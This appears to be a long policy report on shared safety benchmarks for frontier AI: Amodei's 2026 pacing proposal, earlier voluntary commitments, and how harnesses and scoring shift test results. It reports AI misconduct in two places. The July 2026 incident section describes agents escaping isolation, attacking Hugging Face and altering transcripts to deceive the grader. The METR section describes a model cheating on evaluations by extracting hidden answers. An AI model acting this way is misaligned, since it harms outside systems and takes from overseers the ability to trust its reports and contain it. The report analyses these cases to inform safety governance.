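# Common safety benchmarks for frontier AI developers in democracies, and how governments could mediate them

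## What is being proposed, and what is a shared safety benchmark?

A safety benchmark for artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreed test, run and scored in an agreed way, for judging whether an AI model is dangerous or whether its safeguards are adequate. The large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, already test their models before release. They do not yet share a test, or a threshold at which a bad result has the same consequences for all of them. Because agreements between rival companies on how to run their business may break competition law, the best-known proposal for a shared benchmark involves governments.

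That proposal comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), sets out three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate with one another. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek whatever agreement is possible with authoritarian governments. Amodei calls the aim "pacing". Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take the time to make their models behave as intended and to safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

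The second step, the one relevant to shared benchmarks, would have companies agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei grants that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. In a footnote quoted in the law firm Holland & Knight's analysis of the plan, he describes that support as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Antitrust law, the American name for competition law, prohibits agreements among rivals that restrict competition.

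The second step contains two proposals, common standards and limits on the rate of progress, which commentators have tended to treat as one. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, for instance, describes the step only as labs agreeing limits on the rate of progress under an antitrust waiver, and omits the common standards. Yet firms can share a test without agreeing to slow down, much as car makers can use the same crash test and still race each other to market. A limit on progress, by contrast, restricts what a company may build. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggests limiting the computing power that goes into training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. Amodei concedes that companies may be able to game limits on such inputs.

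Some parts of Amodei's plan also received more support than others. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* printed the same-day replies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Neither reply named a test or a level of danger that the companies might agree on.

### The terms, and one rule to hold them together

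A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. That level rises whenever somebody builds a better model, which makes it hard to write into law, so drafters use substitutes. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework, published by Anthropic in June 2026, that would cover developers who train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and who also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, prints the objection that today's frontier models take about 10^27 operations, so the 10^25 line in sample legislation from Anthropic is one hundredth of the real frontier. The money conditions weaken this objection to the June framework, since few small companies would meet them. But the figure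 is clearly out of date, and Anthropic itself proposed to review the criteria every year and to move in time from counting computation to measuring capability, which requires a benchmark.

A test becomes a rule when it is paired with a capability threshold and a safeguard requirement. The threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which extra safeguards are required, and the requirement is what the developer must have in place once a model crosses it. Several companies have already made their own promises of this kind. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls them "if-then commitments" and admits that they are often vague and thinly justified. He compares them to an early version of a product, which a company releases, finds fault with and improves. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic.

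Together, the terms give this rule: if a model exceeds a stated level on a cyberattack test, its developer must show that named safeguards work before releasing the model.

Suppose several companies have adopted the rule with these invented details. The test has 100 tasks. In each, the model has to break into a practice copy of a company's computer network and fetch a marked file without human help. The threshold is 40 tasks solved, and a model that reaches it needs two safeguards. The first is a filter that stops the model from helping with attacks. Hired attackers make 200 attempts to get such help, and no more than 10 may succeed. The second is security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without any filter. The security must stop a second hired team from stealing the weights during a 30-day test.

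A developer finishes a model called Heron, which solves 52 of the 100 tasks in testing. That puts it over the line, so the developer must show that its safeguards work before releasing it. In the first trial of the filter, attackers get through 23 times, so the developer delays the release and spends six weeks rebuilding the filter. In a new trial, attackers get through 7 times. The second team has meanwhile failed to reach the weights, so the developer releases Heron. If Heron had solved only 31 tasks, the developer could have released it immediately without extra safeguards.

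The rule doesn't limit the pace of development. Heron's developer lost six weeks of sales because of a bad filter, but it could have begun training a successor on the first day of the wait. Holland & Knight, however, reads Amodei's second step as requiring a model with "capability X" to satisfy "alignment certifications Y and Z" before further development *or* deployment. If Heron's developer couldn't train anything stronger until the filter worked, the safety standard would also limit progress. The two halves of Amodei's second step are therefore separable only while everyone is clear about whether a failed test delays deployment, further development, or both.

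The numbers are the least certain part of the rule. Whoever chose 40 had to guess how well success on a practice network predicts success on a real one, and could reasonably have chosen 25 or 60.

### What happened in July 2026

Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

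In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, on about 1,200 AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own. According to Holland & Knight, roughly 95 percent of them ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, they began to communicate through a software repository that their closed-off environments shared. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), citing an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that around 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that one ran code on an outside company's systems. The agents also tried to deceive the automated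 grader by altering the transcripts of what they had done. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. He fears that a more capable swarm behaving the same way could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though he does not claim to have measured this risk.

The incident gave the proposal its urgency, but it fits the Heron rule badly. Most of the agents ran a model that OpenAI had not released, and the attack took place during a cyberattack test, so a rule that applies at release would not have prevented it. To cover such cases, a common standard would have to address what companies do with models internally, including how securely they run dangerous tests. Il Foglio calls for narrower measures: certified containment of test environments, quick reporting of incidents and full civil liability for negligent releases.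 It doubts that the world needs a pact on the pace of technology to stop an agent from escaping a badly configured sandbox. That seems right for the July incident alone, but it does not answer Amodei's point that today's containment may be inadequate for more capable models.

### Why a company hesitates to go first

If the danger is real, a company could adopt the Heron rule by itself. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* gives the usual explanation for why it might not. When one company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to slow down first, even though all of them may think it wise. OpenAI wrote something similar into its safety framework in 2025, saying that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Under a common rule,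 rivals would also face the six weeks of filter work that Heron's developer would otherwise take on alone.

Il Foglio points out that the parts of the plan burden different companies. Letting evaluators into the building requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality, which makes its promise believable. The later steps would also bind its competitors. This explains why some suspect bad faith, but it isn't proof, since a common rule has to bind competitors to work.

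David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put this suspicion bluntly in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. He argued that their two companies are the frontier, so they need nobody's permission, and that their exposure to product liability already gives them a selfish reason to be careful. Some evidence supports him, since both companies have delayed training without a government having to arrange it. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks over the hacking abilities of its model Astra, and Anthropic later put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

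But those are delays of weeks, and Amodei hopes that pacing could add "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which takes Sacks's side, puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that figure is roughly right, two leading companies that stopped for a year would lose their lead while others kept advancing. A company can manage a Heron-sized delay on its own, but probably not one that long. Amodei would prefer to solve this by regulating every American frontier company, because regulation would also reach "those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

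### Three things a government could do

Townhall quotes another passage of the September essay, in which Amodei says it would help for the US government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions". This description of government mediation could cover any of three quite different jobs.

A government could convene the companies. Officials would set an agenda and keep a record, but the companies would still make the decisions. In the example, they would settle on 40 tasks at this meeting. Convening requires little technical skill and no new powers.

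A government could also supply the tests and judge the results. An official or a government-licensed evaluator would then tell Heron's developer that 52 is over the limit and that 23 successful attacks are too many. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed something close to this, with mandatory testing for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency modelled on the US aviation regulator or private bodies under government inspection could do the testing, and the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks.

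Critics object most strongly to the choice of evaluator. Sacks says that METR, which Amodei names as an example, is too entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent. The American Conservative adds that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. If these objections are right, they are a reason to prefer a public tester to a private one. Townhall does not think a public tester would help, because it expects the agency's advisers to come from nonprofits with the same donors.

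The remaining job is to make the agreement lawful through a waiver, a statute or official guidance. Amodei's footnote presents waivers as an alternative to mediation, but only a government can provide either. People disagree about how much legal help the companies need. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former American antitrust officials doubt that cooperation on safety requires any exemption.

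A government can do one of these jobs without doing the others. It might host the meeting and leave the testing to private evaluators, or run excellent tests for each company separately without the companies ever agreeing on a shared benchmark. An argument for or against "government mediation" in general therefore does little to show whether a government should do any particular job.

### From an agreement to a law

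By the end of November, Amodei had moved from agreement towards legislation. In the September version of his second step, companies coordinated and governments supported them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates that step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, and outlines a law based on five principles. A law had begun to look possible by then. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

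The detailed proposals focus on the United States. The September plan referred to democratic countries, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes its June framework, says the company wrote the framework mainly with the US federal government in mind. Amodei also wants the November principles in US federal law if possible.

Two of the five principles could work without any common benchmark. The first would require companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and each company could choose its own tests for the assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, supports the requirement but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. A common test would make gaming harder. The second principle, embedded evaluators, needs even less agreement between companies, because an evaluator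 working inside a company can check it against its own promises.

The proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. To decide which models are significantly more capable, and to do so consistently across companies, the law would need a common measure of ability, even if it attached no safeguards to the result. Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports as 14 days. A wait that much shorter than 60 days is about what one would expect from a company that has to bear the delay alone. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that even the longer proposed wait would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement.

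Under the principle of testing and auditing, the government could block a model's release, training or internal use if it found the risk unacceptable. If an agency judged each model case by case, two companies with equally dangerous models might get different answers. In his June essay, Amodei asked for protection against such arbitrary or political decisions. The most natural protection is a published test with a published threshold.

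The last principle, pacing the frontier, is the Heron rule backed by statute. According to Hot Air's summary, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds along with safety and security requirements. It would block the training or deployment of models that pass the thresholds without meeting the requirements, even if no disaster is imminent. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power. It also connects two parts of his September plan that had been separate, the common standard and the slowdown, by making the standard the means of slowing down.

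Critics who want stronger rules than Amodei proposes have attacked his sincerity and his method. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI likes much of the essay, but says the one federal bill Anthropic has supported did none of the things it recommends and would have let the government block a dangerous model only where catastrophic harm was imminent. He proposes that somebody write a strong bill and see whether Anthropic backs it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case at all, because they say neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a model might later do. They think a pass could do harm, because a company would carry on as dangerously as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

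## What did developers promise from 2023 to 2025, and did they keep it?

Most of the companies that Amodei wants to bind have already made promises about testing and safeguards. Between 2023 and 2025, governments arranged three sets of voluntary commitments, none of which contained a shared test, and many developers signed up to at least one.

### Three agreements

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Four of the promises were to test models for dangerous abilities with help from outsiders, to share information about risks with governments and one another, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward people who report flaws. The other four covered labelling AI-made images and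 sound, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. All eight were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

The promises required companies to look for biological or cyber dangers, but set no threshold of danger above which a company could not release a model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did.

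The Group of Seven large democracies (G7) published a code of conduct in October 2023, at the end of talks known as the Hiroshima process. Its 11 commitments cover data protection, risk management, technical standards and transparency reports, among other things. Governments wrote it for any organisation that builds advanced AI. Companies did not sign it, although they had signed the White House promises, and it sets no thresholds. Some checking began in February 2025, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, launched a voluntary reporting framework based on the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers. These are easier to compare than scattered blog posts because the questions are identical, but they are still the companies' own descriptions.

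The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, come closest to the Heron rule. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Mistral from France. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, unless mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

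That if-then rule has a serious consequence, but each company was to decide for itself what would trigger it. The law firm Freshfields reads the thresholds as whatever each company deems intolerable, and Tech Monitor reported at the time that nobody had agreed a common, precise definition. Companies were to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and explain how they had chosen their thresholds, but nobody had the power to reject a threshold as too high.

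Suppose two Seoul signatories had used the invented cyberattack test from the Heron example, one with a threshold of 40 tasks and the other with a threshold of 80, while a third had chosen a different test. All three would have kept their promise, even though Heron, which solved 52 tasks, would have needed safeguards at the first company but not at the second.

Outside checking was similarly optional, since companies only had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders helped assess their models. They were also to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

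At the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government. But the companies wrote their frameworks, with their own thresholds, before governments had finished that work. If governments had finished first, Seoul might have produced a common benchmark.

### How companies scored on the White House promises

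Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether companies had kept the 2023 promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase from the original text, and scored all 16 signatories. A company got a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described. Two of the researchers scored all 480 cases independently and agreed on 363, about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. Companies had promised "advancing privacy", for example, without saying what would count.

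The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association for frontier safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

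Security for model weights was the weakest area. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it, and none got full marks. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. Only the lower figure fits the other results, because the remaining five companies got at most two points out of three, which keeps the average below 21 percent.

Some of those zeros mean little. Several of the eleven companies largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Meta, another of the eleven, was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, so theft was less of a worry. A company may also have good reason not to describe its defences in public.

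The scores measure what companies published, but only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company could have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it and scored zero. The method could also give companies too much credit. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The scores also can't show whether a promise changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but companies also do this to sell their models.

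The most informative indicator for a government-mediated benchmark is whether companies shared non-public information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

Publishing a framework by February 2025 was the easiest of the Seoul promises to check. In March 2025, METR (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Nvidia and Magic, a start-up. The remaining six original signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were missing from METR's count.

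Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their safety policies before the summit, in September 2023, December 2023 and early 2024, so the Seoul commitments can account for at most seven of the ten. That is still a decent result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. But progress then stopped. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, lists the same twelve companies, although four more had joined the commitments since the summit.

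All sixteen original signatories promised in Seoul that, in the extreme case, they would not develop a model at all. METR, which introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, checked each published framework for common elements. By its count, only six of the sixteen had published one with conditions for halting a model's development: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, and Cohere had neither.

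### One danger, three thresholds

Most of these frameworks cover biological weapons, so the table compares three companies' first serious thresholds for that danger. Anthropic's comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and METR quotes the other two in its December 2025 comparison.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
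| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the help is for | Making or obtaining, and using, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, in reference scenarios |
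| How much help is too much | Enough to help them "significantly" | "Meaningful" assistance | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Compared with what | The threshold names no baseline | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

The three thresholds are worded similarly but can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model can help a chemistry graduate make a known poison capable of killing a few dozen people. It would probably meet OpenAI's threshold, because it helps a novice create a known chemical threat. It may not meet Anthropic's, because a few dozen deaths may not count as catastrophic damage. Whether it meets Google DeepMind's would depend on how many people might try, how often they would succeed, and what counts as severe. The three companies could therefore agree on every fact about this model and still disagree about whether it needs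 safeguards.

Developers even use different terms for people's skill levels. OpenAI calls a person with a basic technical education a "novice", whereas Microsoft's framework calls someone with a science or engineering education "medium-skilled" and sets a separate, higher threshold for help to low-skilled people.

None of the three thresholds in the table contains a number. METR reports that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, but most companies don't. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science is new. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

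### The promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise.

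Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, including that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

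Anthropic also blamed politics and the difficulty of acting alone. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for later levels might also be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had judged its own highest standard for securing model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

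The current policy also includes a common argument about competition: if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". This means it gave up the promise because it expected competition to make a pause self-defeating. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

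A shared benchmark would ease the worry about competition, but a biology test that gives one company inconclusive results would still be inconclusive if several companies used it.

In place of the promise, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as any company is. Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically replacing hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable itself. He still preferred that it give up the commitments openly than break them silently later.

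Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, including those from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a voluntary company survey. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

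The grades are informed opinions, and they cover far more than the promises of 2023 to 2025, including current harms and military work. Anthropic's C+ therefore doesn't measure how many of its promises it kept. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. The finding about pause pledges has stronger evidence behind it than the grades do, because it is based on changes to published documents, and Anthropic's own account confirms its part. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the report as suggesting that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

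### Useful habits, or promises that give way?

Voluntary promises did lead to real safety work. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It switched these on for the relevant models in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same idea. Even the softer goals have had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for attacking its own filters nearly three months before its target date, though the company itself judged whether it had met the goal.

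OpenAI is perhaps the best example of a threshold affecting a company's behaviour. Its framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level. In August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company found that its Astra model might have reached that level in cyberattack ability, so it paused internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security controls.

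In the same month, however, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company explained the change by saying its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date back to 2023, and that it was tightening its safeguards. The new version may well be stricter. But a company has the strongest reason to reconsider a threshold when its model crosses it, which is also when the threshold matters most.

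Karnofsky suggests that critics focus less on the rigour of early frameworks and more on whether companies revise them often and resolve the open questions. Anthropic does well on frequency, with nine versions in less than three years. Whether the changes improved the policy is harder to judge. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the same month it activated its stronger safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Each change may have been sensible, but Anthropic wrote the rules, applied them and decided when to relax them, so it is hard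 for an outsider to tell whether it changed them because of what it had learned or because the changes were convenient.

Critics inside the AI safety movement have been harsher. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of charges by Nathan Calvin, who cites the abandoned promise to pause, among other decisions, and asks what kind of company Anthropic is. Amodei replied by citing costly decisions the company had made, including strict filtering of biological questions and a delay to its Mythos model.

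Both men can be right, because some promises depended more than others on what rivals did. Companies mostly kept the ones they could carry out alone, such as publishing a framework, reporting what a model can do or filtering dangerous questions. Pausing could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals kept going, and four leading companies weakened their promise to do it. Weight security falls in between, because a company can improve it alone only up to a point. It was the weakest area under the White House promises, and the highest level of security is one of Anthropic's main reasons for saying that it needs help.

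Anthropic has continued to delay work since it dropped the pledge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used its postponement of training in late 2026 to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But rivals and governments can't plan around a delay that the company can end at any time, so a pledge would matter more to them than to Anthropic.

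Anthropic's policy still contains a conditional pledge. The company aims to follow its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. To have that confidence, it would need a common measure and someone to check the results, but none of the three agreements provided either.

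## Can one test give the same answer in every laboratory and country?

A shared test with a numerical threshold would avoid the disagreements that companies' vaguely worded thresholds allow, but only if different testers got the same number for the same model. The Heron rule isn't precise enough to ensure that. Two laboratories could both follow it correctly and give Heron 52 and 35, on opposite sides of the threshold of 40.

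To prevent this, the testers would have to agree on at least seven things.

| What to fix | What it means for the Heron test |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The same 100 practice break-ins, all in working order |
| Harness | The tools, instructions and memory that Heron has while it works |
| Elicitation | How much computing Heron may use on each task, and how hard the testers try to improve its results |
| Number of runs | Whether Heron attempts each task once or many times |
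| Scoring rule | Whether one success in ten is enough, and what happens if Heron fetches the file by cheating |
| Model version | Which saved copy of Heron the testers use, since its developer may still be training it |
| Safeguards | The filter is off while testers measure what Heron can do, and on while they attack the filter |

Tasks can be faulty even when every laboratory runs the same files. OpenAI's audits found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used programming tests. If a task's automatic checker rejects correct answers, every model fails that task, however able it is. Thirteen such tasks could lower Heron's score from 52 to 39, and its developer could then release it without any safeguards.

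The last item matters because a low score can mean either a weak model or a good filter. The Heron rule treats these two cases differently, so testers need a copy of the model without its filter, which usually only the developer can supply. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided both the finished model and a version that METR (2026) calls "railfree". A tester with access only to the public product could not have made the same measurement.

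### Harness and elicitation

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. The games measure learning, not danger, but the results show how much the harness can affect a score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score came from its standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

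The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning the testers allowed. In the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent depending on the reasoning setting. With OpenAI's features, it scored at least 96.7 percent, even with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

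OpenAI had objected to the standard harness before Astra's launch. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the standard harness and 38.3 percent once the company switched on the same two features. Without them, the model lost its private reasoning after every move and, in long games, the record of its earliest moves. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its customers use. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is the same for every company, to make comparisons fair, and now publishes both results.

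For a safety benchmark, OpenAI has the better argument, since somebody planning a cyberattack would use whatever settings work best. But OpenAI looked for the missing settings because a low score puzzled it and made its model look bad. A low score on the Heron test would let a developer skip the safeguards, so the people who know the model best would have little reason to find out what had gone wrong. A shared benchmark could address this by requiring both harnesses and counting the higher score towards the threshold. Testers would still need to know each company's models well enough to notice when its preferred harness was poor.

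A model's score can also depend on how much computing the test allows. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more computing than usual on five benchmarks, using the same harness throughout. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, they raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average, though they used only 12 problems. A larger budget also added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, but less than half a point on a medical benchmark and on SWE-bench Pro.

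Allowing retries raised scores on all five benchmarks, by between 6 and 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and only 9 when it didn't. Real attackers often get this kind of feedback, because they can see whether a break-in worked. Testers who allow one attempt and give no feedback may underestimate the danger.

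McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets, so a threshold tied to a small fixed budget would become more lenient with each generation, even if its wording stayed the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and where most of these researchers work, limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare results over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that this limit understates what the models can do. McFadyen and colleagues suggest reporting scores across a range of budgets. The Heron rule could then apply if a model solved 40 tasks at any budget up to an agreed maximum.

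### What counts as a success?

Two laboratories can also see a model do the same thing and score it differently. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used interim submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

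METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted them as failures, its usual practice, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The uncertainty was large even under a single scoring rule. The 95 percent interval for the first estimate ran from 5 to 40 hours. The interval for the second ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

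Any of the three rules could be right for some purpose. A model that steals the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can program, but it has shown that it can find and exploit a weakness in a computer system, which is close to what the Heron test tries to measure. The companies would have to choose one rule before seeing the results, and they would need a common way of detecting cheating. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the scoring rule can't be separated entirely from the harness.

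METR considered none of its three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but an evaluator with different information or a different view of the trend could reach another one, and a shared test is supposed to reduce the need for this kind of judgement.

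### How much can ten runs prove?

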